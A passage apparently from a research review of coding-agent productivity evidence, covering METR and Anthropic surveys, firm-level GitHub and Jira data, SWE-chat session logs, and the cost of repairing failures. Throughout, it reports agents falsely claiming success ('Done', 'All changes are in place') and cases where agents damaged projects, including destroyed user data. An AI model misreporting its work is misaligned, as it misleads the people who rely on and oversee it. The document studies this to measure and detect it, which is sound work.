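The sample may also overrepresent AI enthusiasts. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. It paid about 70% of participants. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. If heavy users were more likely to answer, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

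METR found the answers broadly consistent with one another. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for having too many anomalies, although about two thirds of respondents had at least one. But answers to the "months" and "fraction" questions differed noticeably. They should have matched, since someone who needs two months to produce the same value would produce half of it in one. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the answers were right, because Ben could report 4x in three different ways and still be wrong about his two failures.

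METR looked closely at the seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see public work from two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match its sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

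METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans toward the explanation that its staff knew about earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains, so they lowered their estimates. They may also have lowered them too far, or AI may help less in their jobs.

### Uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

The difference between 3x and 1.4–2x may come partly from people changing what they work on. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Old tasks are those a person would do without AI, and new tasks are those they choose to do with AI.

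Suppose a programmer works 40 hours a week. Without AI, she builds eight features, which take five hours each. With AI, a feature takes four hours, and a data dashboard takes two hours instead of 30. Her team could use four dashboards a week, each worth as much as one feature. She would never have spent 30 hours on a dashboard, but spending two is worthwhile. She now builds eight features in 32 hours and four dashboards in the remaining eight.

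| Uplift | What it compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | Time for the eight features without and with AI | 40 / 32 hours | 1.25x |
| In value | Time to produce the new week's value without AI, as 12 features, and with AI | 60 / 40 hours | 1.5x |
| On new tasks | Time for eight features and four dashboards without and with AI | 160 / 40 hours | 4x |

All three figures are correct. The value figure is higher than the old-task figure because she switched to dashboards only where they were worth more than the features she could have built in the same time. The new-task figure is highest because it counts each dashboard as 30 hours of work. PulseAugur's *METR paper differentiates AI productivity uplift across old, new, and value-based tasks*, a short summary of the paper, gives the same ordering and mentions a parallel with price indices. An inflation figure depends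 on whether economists price the goods people bought before prices changed or those they bought afterwards.

A small amount of new work can account for most of the new-task figure. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the speed gain for the week is 3.9x (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). METR expected many such cases and was surprised that the survey's speed and value answers were not further apart.

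False success claims affect the three measures differently. If two of the programmer's four dashboards show wrong numbers and nobody notices, she will still report 1.5x or 4x, depending on which question she is asked. If we count only correct work, her uplift is 1.25x in value and 2.5x on new tasks. If all four dashboards are wrong, both figures fall to 1x, because she has produced the same eight features as before. Her uplift on old tasks is 1.25x in both cases, since all the features work.

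People may also be least likely to notice failures on new tasks, because AI lets them take on work they don't know how to do themselves.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who mostly had access to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) reports that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and estimated an average productivity gain of 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a gain of 20%.

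Staff also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. Since they used Claude for 59% of their work, that is about 16% of everything they did. It included data dashboards, extra tests and exploratory projects that would not have been worth doing by hand. This work counts in full toward uplift on new tasks but adds nothing to uplift on old ones, so what the reported 50% gain means depends on which tasks people had in mind. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may think of the new tasks, which would inflate their answers.

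The 50% figure does include some of the time lost to failures. Some staff said they spent more time on certain kinds of task with Claude, often because they had to debug and clean up its code. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, and many described checking what Claude produced. Hidden failures were therefore probably rarer among these staff than among people who check less.

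But Anthropic's staff also used Claude outside their own fields. One engineer who normally works on servers built a complex user interface that impressed the company's designers. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way". It had a flaw that only an experienced person would recognise. A colleague without that experience might have accepted the proposal and counted the time as saved.

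Anthropic notes that the answers weren't anonymous and that its employees may have been generous about the company's own product. About half of the respondents answered posts in the company's Slack channels, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. Anthropic also notes that the self-reported 50% gain roughly matches a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer. But an engineer who accepts and merges faulty work raises both numbers, so the match is weaker support for the self-reports than it looks.

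METR (2026) reviewed a later survey of Anthropic's staff, which Anthropic had used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgement on other evidence.

Staff reports put the productivity gain from Anthropic's Mythos model at 4x. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes testing that figure by asking whether Anthropic would give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The researcher considered a gain that large very unlikely. Someone who writes code four times as fast but spends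 most of the day on other things could honestly report a 4x gain that would not pass this test.

### Staff estimates beside measured progress

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also reviewed employee surveys and data on staffing, training compute and the performance of unreleased models. METR published the results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

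METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. The estimate is based mainly on an index of many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

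Staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in October in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The gap between 12x and 2x doesn't prove that staff were exaggerating. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes to people's own work and half to waiting for training runs. Making people 12 times as fast would then speed up the whole process by only about 1.8x, and making them six times as fast would speed it up by about 1.7x, so measured progress could hardly show which figure was right. The baselines probably differ too. Staff were presumably comparing their speed with what it would be without AI, while METR's comparison period includes months when they already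 used Claude for much of their work.

Measured progress is less exposed than the polls to false success claims. If an agent convinces a researcher that a failed experiment worked, the researcher may feel faster, but the false result won't make the next model better. However, the index has the usual weaknesses of benchmarks, and METR is uncertain how far gains on well-specified tasks carry over to other work.

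Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Most, but not all, of the METR team supported the estimate of about 2x, and readers can't see the evidence the team disagreed about.

Small differences in such estimates can matter. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed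 the company's early-warning threshold in July.

### What surveys can find that trials miss

Surveys can help fill gaps left by trials. METR (2026) found in its second developer experiment that trials can lose the keenest AI users and the tasks where AI helps most. Surveys can include both because they don't ask anyone to give up AI. They are also cheap enough to repeat with each new model, while trials get more expensive as the work people must do without AI takes longer relative to work done with it.

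Surveys can also ask about benefits that task times don't show. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. A trial with a fixed task list would measure how much faster people run the experiments on the list, but not the value of the ones they would otherwise never have tried.

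Developers in the 2025 trial were better at predicting where AI would help than how much. A company could therefore also use a survey to choose which kinds of work to measure properly, even if it ignored the reported multipliers.

METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing answers from managers or productivity researchers over those from the people doing the work. Managers may know a task in less detail, but they are better placed to see problems the work causes for other people. Ben's manager, for example, might know that a colleague had spent a day repairing his work.

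Asking what people would give up for AI is another way to test their answers. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously, it had to estimate salaries, and most of the benefit goes to employers. It suggests removing some participants' access for a month, which would make the choice real. Even then, people would value AI by the results they believe they are getting, including any failures they have mistaken for finished work.

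## What do usage logs and company data count as output?

Usage logs and company records count events such as commits, merged pull requests and closed tickets, so they don't depend on how productive people feel. But false reports of success can add to many of these counts. In the large datasets published in 2026, the amount of code grew much more than the amount of finished software. Company data rarely include the agents' reports, which are needed to calculate f, the share of claimed successes that are not real.

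### Code and finished tasks at about 700 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells companies software for tracking their engineering teams. Jellyfish combines staff records, coding activity from services such as GitHub, tasks from trackers such as Jira, calendars, and records of who used GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code.

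The usage records show when each firm adopted AI. *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* is an earlier post by Chen and Stratton about assistants, which suggest code or answer questions. It dates adoption from a firm's first use of a business licence, so developers who were already using AI through personal accounts would make the measured effect smaller.

Chen and Stratton then compared firms that adopted agents at different times, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and a similar firm waits until November. If pull requests rise between those months by 30% at the first firm and 7% at the second, the estimated effect is 23 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks,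 legal approval and pilots take, which plausibly has little to do with growth, but a firm expecting a busy year might hurry its approvals.

After firms adopted agents, they wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by completed projects and resolved Jira issues, which firms close once the code is in use. Both rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant. The estimates ruled out a rise in output of more than 12%, but not a modest gain.

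Counting finished issues could miss a productivity gain if firms did more work in each issue. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time. They also found no significant change in employment, but could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering staff, which would mean higher productivity if output stayed the same.

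A revision dated November 14 weakens the finding that output did not rise. The revision covers 655 firms and extends the data to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). *Produktivität mit KI* (Software Architektur im Stream, 2026), a German podcast episode about the paper, gives the same number of firms and 720,542 developers. Resolved issues now rise by 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton call borderline, compared with a 12% limit in the earlier version. The estimate may have risen because newer agents helped more or because the set of firms changed.

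The table's review figures for the August version come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline |
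| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In the newer data, the gain in pull requests is more than twice as large as the gain in resolved issues.

### Why reviews take longer

Reviews take longer when reviewers catch false success claims, but also when they simply have more to read. A junior engineer quoted by Pipeline Mag worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and looked at the junior's work about once a week. In a queue like that, extra pull requests lead to longer waits even if they contain no errors.

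The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back rose from 13% to 25%. Larger changes are a less likely explanation, because Pipeline Mag reports no significant change in the size of pull requests. Higher volume alone doesn't explain the rise either. If a firm used to open 100 pull requests, reviewers would have accepted 87 without changes. With 23% more pull requests and 25% of them sent back, reviewers would accept about 92 without changes, an increase of only about 6%.

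The higher share suggests that agents' drafts need more repair, but firms may also have become stricter about review. The junior engineer said that after AI-written code caused outages, a new rule required senior approval for such code. A reviewer might then send back work that would have passed a year earlier.

Even if the drafts are worse, the data don't show whether anyone made a false claim about them. Suppose an agent says that an import tool handles three file formats when it handles only one, and a reviewer notices and requests changes. GitHub would record the same event if the agent had admitted that two formats were missing, or if the code worked but the reviewer disliked its structure.

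The longer review times also don't directly measure hours of labour. Woodruff reports that in the November version, the active part of a review took 58.5% longer. If reviewers had spent 58.5% more time reading each pull request, with 35.7% more pull requests to review, total review work would have more than doubled. Yet Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%, while coding labour fell by 22.7%. The review times therefore probably include pauses when nobody was reading.

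Some evidence suggests that the extra review is working. Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. If they stayed exactly level while pull requests rose by 35.7%, bug reports per pull request fell by about a quarter. This is evidence against a large increase in failures that users notice. But users can't report faults they haven't found, and the newest code had little time to fail before the data ended. Woodruff adds that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on production incidents.

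A firm's cycle times can also fall while its reviews get longer. Cycle time usually covers a change's whole path to completion, so faster coding can outweigh slower review. Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* reports rising pull-request volume and falling cycle times between November 2025 and January 2026, but Jellyfish says that judging productivity requires looking at the features a company ships.

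### Code that developers keep

The September 2026 version of SWE-chat, the public dataset of agent sessions, contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, more than three times as many sessions as the April release. Baumann and colleagues replayed the agents' file edits to follow each line from when an agent wrote it until the developer committed or discarded it.

Commits included 59.4% of the code that agents wrote. People deleted about 30% before committing, and agents themselves rewrote most of the remaining uncommitted code. Excluding those rewritten lines from the total raises the committed share to 65.4%. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

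These rates cover only the 47.7% of sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match clearly to committed code. They also don't measure how often agents make false claims. A developer may delete working code after choosing another approach, or commit broken code because the agent said it worked.

For the same reason, a higher survival rate may mean better code or less scrutiny. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines each for Ana and Ben, and 300 of each person's lines are faulty. Ana checks every line and deletes the faulty ones, so her survival rate is 70%. Ben commits all 1,000 lines without checking them, so his rate is 100%.

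In the SWE-chat data, 65.0% of the agent's output survived in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. In collaborative sessions, where the person also wrote some of the code, 55.9% survived. Baumann and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agents did better work in vibe coding sessions or the users checked it less closely.

Survival has risen by about 15 points from 44.3% in the April release. Vibe coding became more common over the year, but even a 30-point rise in its share of these sessions would add only about three points to the average. Better agents may account for much of the rest, but the two releases also describe rather different groups of users, since the number of repositories more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%.

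Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the agent's response. Pushback includes corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work. In one reported failure, an agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken. But pushback also includes changing the requirements halfway through, which isn't necessarily the agent's fault. Zhang's figure for severe misrepresentation of success is far lower, at about 2% of sessions.

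The pushback figure is approximate because a small language model classified the prompts. In a test on 100 prompts, it agreed with human labels 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. The pushback rate also leaves out failures that users don't notice, and it may be higher where faults are easier to see. It reached 74% for work on user interfaces, where a person can see at once that a button is in the wrong place.

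### Sessions missing from the log

Another language model read each session and rated its success from 0 to 100. The average was 73.2, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. But SWE-chat only receives a session's log if the developer commits it. If a developer throws away all of the agent's output, the session may never enter the data.

Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a is the share of all sessions that developers abandoned without a record, and each of those scores zero, then

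average success = 73.2 × (1 − a).

If a is 20%, or one missing session for every four recorded, the average falls to 58.6. This figure shows how far a plausible number of missing failures could move the result. It is not an estimate of true success, because nobody knows the real share and some abandoned sessions may have been partly useful.

The ratings can also count recorded failures as successes. The model's instructions were to look for signs of user satisfaction and to treat commits as strong evidence of success. A user who believes a false claim of success may thank the agent and commit the code, leaving signs in the transcript that earn a high score.

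### What a committed line costs

Baumann and colleagues calculated each session's cost from the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and the model's price per token, then divided it by the number of committed lines. The median cost per 100 lines was $2.71 for vibe coding, $0.92 for collaborative sessions, and $1.33 for sessions in which people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent only for help.

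Some of the difference may come from the denominator, which includes lines that people wrote. Those lines use few or no tokens, and the calculation leaves out the cost of developers' time. If an agent costs $2.71 for every 100 lines it writes, and a person writes another 200, the cost per 100 committed lines falls to about $0.90, almost the same as the collaborative figure, even though the agent is no more efficient. Collaborative sessions used less computing per line, but a company would have to add wages to know which way of working is cheaper.

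Cost per line also makes wordy code look cheap. An agent that writes 300 lines for a job that needs 100 can spend twice as much as an agent that writes 100 and still have a lower cost per line.

Missing sessions affect this figure too, because abandoned work costs money but adds no committed lines. If a fifth of all sessions were missing and cost as much on average as the recorded ones, total spending would be 25% higher than recorded for the same amount of committed code.

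Some committed lines also introduce security problems. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after a commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for commits written by people alone. The findings included flaws that could let an attacker run commands or tamper with a database query.

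A finding is a warning, not proof that an attacker could get in. One rule, which flags automation scripts that refer to outside code by a label whose contents can change, produced a third of the findings. Vibe coders may write more of these scripts, and people weren't randomly assigned to a way of working, so the gap doesn't measure how much riskier an agent would make the same task. Still, vibe-coded work had both the highest survival rate and the most findings per line, which makes it hard to treat survival as a measure of quality. This is also consistent with users examining the code less closely, although they pushed back about as often as in other sessions.

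### From code to releases

Demirer and colleagues tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, from writing code to releasing it. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less common. They added up the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

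With all three, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, changed 3.9 times as many files, made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but made only 1.3 times as many releases. The largest drop, between lines and files, comes before anyone else reviews the work, so slow review can't explain it. Much of the growth in lines therefore probably reflects longer code rather than more finished work.

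Pipeline Mag quotes figures for a larger sample of more than 500,000 developers, in which commits rose by 240% instead of 180% and releases again rose by 30%. Releases rose more than resolved issues did at the Harvard firms, but the studies cover different people and count different things. Demirer and colleagues mainly measured public projects and the developers who adopted the tools, while Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including staff who may rarely have used an agent.

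Demirer and colleagues explain the fading gains with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. A simple version with equal weights is

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is finished output, C is code and H is human effort, all starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by about 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26%, and even an unlimited amount adds almost nothing more.

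False claims would shrink the gain further, because people would spend some of their effort finding and repairing failures. If this work took 10% of H while the amount of code doubled, the gain in output would fall from 21% to about 10%.

More releases don't necessarily mean more use. Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, using ratings or downloads to measure use. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps were poor or whether good ones needed longer to find users.

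DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked AI adoption in 2025 to higher throughput (how quickly and how often teams put changes into use) and greater instability (how often those changes cause failures or need unplanned repairs). The results come from a survey, so they show an association and depend on which failures the teams noticed.

Instability can raise the count of deployments (changes put into use), because a team usually deploys a repair as another change. Suppose a team used to make 100 deployments a month, including 10 repairs, and now makes 120, including 24 repairs. Its total deployments have risen by 20%, but its deployments of new work have risen by only about 7%, from 90 to 96.

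### Which counts a false claim inflates most easily

The common measures of output differ in how many people have to accept a false claim before it raises the total. This ranking runs from the easiest to inflate to the hardest:

| Rank | Count | What raises it | How a false claim gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lines of code | The agent writes text into a file | The code counts whether or not it works |
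| 2 | Commits | The agent or developer saves a set of changes | An agent can commit broken work by itself |
| 3 | Merged pull requests | Someone accepts the changes into the project | The reviewer misses the failure or trusts the report |
| 4 | Closed tickets | Someone marks the task as finished, ideally after the code is in use | The failure gets through review and deployment |
| 5 | Releases | The team publishes a version | The failure ships along with other work |
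| 6 | Use by customers | People choose the product and keep using it | Customers don't notice the failure, or put up with it |

In r6748, the session with the misdirected push, the agent had already written and committed code when it first reported "Done". The first two counts would have included that work, but a count of merged pull requests would not have, because the pull request still showed conflicts.

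The order of the middle rows depends on company rules. Closed tickets are a stronger measure than merges at the Harvard firms because tickets there are resolved after the code is deployed. But if a company lets an agent close its own tickets, or closes them automatically when a pull request opens, a false claim can inflate the number of closed tickets more easily than the number of merges.

A merge is also a weaker check when an agent does the reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written. An agent that misunderstood a task may repeat the mistake when it reviews the result. The survey didn't measure how many pull requests this affects, and the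 share may be small. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the Harvard firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests.

Targets can weaken the check further. Woodruff points out that approval times fall both when a company makes real reviews faster and when its reviewers stop reading the code properly. A company that rewards merges, like the one that set out to double merges per engineer, gives its staff a reason to accept an agent's report without checking it.

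Later counts are harder to inflate but are weaker measures of the agent's work. A team that releases once a month will make 12 releases a year whether its agents finish 50 tasks or 500. Customer use is the hardest of the six to inflate with a false report, but it also depends on price, marketing and competitors, and it can take months to change. It misses faults that customers can't see, such as a database that an agent left open to attack.

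## What does it cost to find and repair a failure reported as success?

The cost has three parts: checking every claim of success, including the true ones; repairing the failures those checks expose; and dealing with the failures nobody notices until they cause trouble, often for someone who had no part in the original task. Researchers have best measured the repair of failures caught at once, though mostly in agent time rather than human hours. They have barely measured the cost of failures found later. There seems to be no study that follows work falsely reported as successful after it is accepted and adds up the hours or money spent fixing it.

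| Cost | When it arises | Who usually bears it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | After every report of success, true or false | The developer who set the task, and reviewers | Partly measured, usually mixed with other review work |
| Repairing failures caught at once | In the same session or review | The same developer, and whoever pays for the computing | Well measured in messages and agent time, but not in human hours |
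| Paying for failures found later | Days to years after acceptance | Colleagues, maintainers and customers | Almost unmeasured in hours or money |

The average cost of one claimed success is

v + f·d·r + f·(1 − d)·L,

where v is the cost of checking the claim, f is the share of claims that are false, and d is the share of false claims that the check catches. A caught failure costs r on average to repair, and a missed one eventually costs L.

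Suppose checking an agent's claim of success takes 5 minutes, 10% of claims are false, and checking catches 80% of the false ones. A caught failure takes 30 minutes to repair, and a missed one takes 5 hours. Checking and repair then take an average of 5 + 2.4 + 6 = 13.4 minutes per claim. Only 2% of claims are missed failures, but repairing them takes more time than all the checking. If the developer stops checking, the average rises to 30 minutes. But if colleagues do the later repairs, the developer's own time falls from 7.4 minutes per claim to zero.

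### Checking every claim

Time spent checking is hard to separate from other work. Developers in METR's 2025 trial spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, but this figure combines checks with repairs. The longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found across firms include waiting and ordinary disagreements about design. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites an analysis in which 9.9% of agent-written methods (named blocks of code) disappeared during review. Reviewers may have spent time on code that never entered the project, but a count of methods doesn't show how much.

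The effort a check takes is also a poor guide to its value. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, a user wanted a drop-down list of domains on a web page. The agent updated one form, ran a successful build and reported "All changes are in place." The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. Repeating the build would not have revealed this, but opening the page would have within seconds.

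Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the transcript. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87% of the claims that human annotators had judged unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. These rates imply about 460 alarms, so a person who examined only those would look at a fifth of the claims and miss about 63 unfaithful ones. Someone would still have to pay for a model to read every transcript. The detector would also miss failures that left no sign in the transcript, such as a bug that the agent's tests didn't cover.

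### Repairing failures caught at once

Yang and colleagues also traced what happened after a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They counted all activity that dealt with the disputed claim, from investigating it to finishing omitted work and checking the repair, but excluded unrelated requests the user made along the way. The timings come from 286 cases. The other rows come from slightly fewer, except for output tokens, which were available for only 188.

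| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Output tokens | 12,135 | 5,318.5 | 24,736.7 |
| Recorded time, in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The mean time is more than twice the median because a minority of repairs are long and account for much of the total. A company budgeting time for 100 such failures should use the mean, which gives about 21 hours, rather than the median, which gives only about nine.

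Those hours include only the time when the agent was responding or running tools. Yang and colleagues excluded the gap between each agent message and the user's next one, when the user reads the reply, thinks about it and perhaps restarts the program to try the feature again. If this took three minutes before each of the 4.29 turns, the average case would last almost 13 minutes longer, roughly double the recorded time. But a developer who does other work while the agent runs loses less than the recorded time.

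The sample contains only failures that users noticed and agents admitted. Follow-up time can't be measured for failures that nobody noticed, and failures that the agent kept denying might take longer to settle.

Some cases were minor. In one, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. When the user asked how, the agent recounted and found 10. Correcting the error then required an edit to the project's status file and a pull request. Other repairs took longer. An agent pushed a fix for a check that was failing on Windows, and after further attempts the user reported that it was "still failing in CI", the project's automatic checks. The user offered to move the session to a Windows machine.

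A false report doesn't cause all of the work that follows it. In r6748, the agent would have had to send its changes to the contributor's copy of the project even if it had admitted at once that the pull request still showed conflicts. Because it falsely reported "Done", the developer also had to discover the problem and object. To isolate this extra work, researchers would have to compare false reports with failures that agents admitted immediately, which Yang and colleagues didn't do. However, correcting a productivity figure that stops at "Done" requires counting all of the follow-up work.

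Users are also dissatisfied more often in these cases. Yang and colleagues classified 40.28% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Excluding the users' first objections, the share was still 30.71%. The false reports may account for only part of the difference, because broken software annoys people even when an agent describes it honestly.

### Lost effort and lasting damage

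Tang and colleagues classified the harm in all 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done. Fewer than a quarter of these involved inaccurate self-reports, so the results describe agents' mistakes in general.

In 90.50% of the episodes, the mistake made extra work for the developer and reduced their trust but did not materially change the project or any other system. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Eleven episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, the developer said an agent's changes to a login service had destroyed user data.

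The distinction between lost effort and easily reversed damage is uncertain. A language model assigned the severity labels, which matched expert judgments only 64% of the time in a sample of 100. A second model often separated these two categories differently, but both models put hard-to-reverse damage below 2%.

Only 9.33% of the episodes showed a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the developer corrected the agent, which then fixed the problem. Agents corrected themselves in 2.99%, and developers took over the work in the remaining 5.52%. The other 90.67% may well have been resolved too, since people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that a fix worked.

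Lasting damage was rare partly because people were watching. Tang and colleagues argue that developers do the work of correcting mistakes as they happen, before they can spread. This may become harder as people delegate more. Among the episodes that did cause damage, 31.03% of those with command-line agents affected the wider project, for example by putting work on the wrong branch. The share was 12.70% for agents built into code editors, which developers tend to supervise more closely. Tang and colleagues judged harm from the conversation alone, so they could not count damage that surfaced after the session ended.

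### Failures found later

The cost of a failure that gets past the developer is much harder to measure. Whoever repairs it months later may not know that it began with an agent's false report, and the repair will look like ordinary maintenance. Most researchers have therefore compared AI-assisted code with other code, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of hidden failures from those of poor design.

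Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, come closest to separating the two. They built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the code human developers had left after the earlier tasks and once from the code the agent itself had left. Hidden tests checked the results. The agent began each task in a fresh session, and nobody told it that its earlier work had failed.

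Agents completed the new task with all earlier tests still passing in 33.6% of 1,996 comparisons when they started from the developers' code, and in 19.6% when they started from their own. In 68% of the comparisons, the agent's own code already failed some of the earlier tests. When agents started from this failing code, only 1.9% of tasks ended with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when the same tasks started from the developers' code.

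Part of that gap is automatic, because an old failure counts against the new task unless the agent repairs it. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often. In one project, an agent's faulty line-splitting logic failed the first task's tests. The agent then reused that logic in the next task and failed again.

The penalty disappeared when the agent's code had passed all the earlier tests. On those tasks, excluding a few that the earlier changes had already solved or that could not be checked, agents succeeded 57.0% of the time when starting from their own code and 54.3% when starting from the developers' code, a difference of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). This suggests that unrepaired failures made the later tasks harder, and that working agent code was about as easy to build on as human code.

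Pan and colleagues measured how often agents succeeded but not how long people would need to repair the failures. They also didn't compare the agents' reports with the results, so some of these failures may not have been hidden. For 28% of the starting points that failed earlier tests, the agent had produced no valid change in the preceding task, which a user would probably have noticed.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily human developers could extend code that others had written with AI. First, 76 people added a feature to a Java web application, 39 of them with AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of a new group of developers one of these solutions to extend without AI. The 75 who finished took a median of 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), and its confidence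 interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. Code quality scores were nearly identical, at 8.49 and 8.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

This is encouraging evidence about working code, but the experiment excluded most of the failures that matter here. Borg and colleagues removed every first-stage solution that failed the acceptance tests, so no second-stage developer inherited one. They applied the same rule to the second stage, so if confusing code led someone to give up, the comparison left out that person's lost hours too. The experiment was also small, with only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and the 39 people who worked with AI mostly used the completion and chat tools of late 2024 rather than autonomous agents.

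Evidence from whole projects is less reassuring. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted the Cursor editor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It used a difference-in-differences design, as Chen and Stratton did. After adoption, warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose 30.3%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose 41.6%. Both increases lasted, while the gain in development speed faded after two months.

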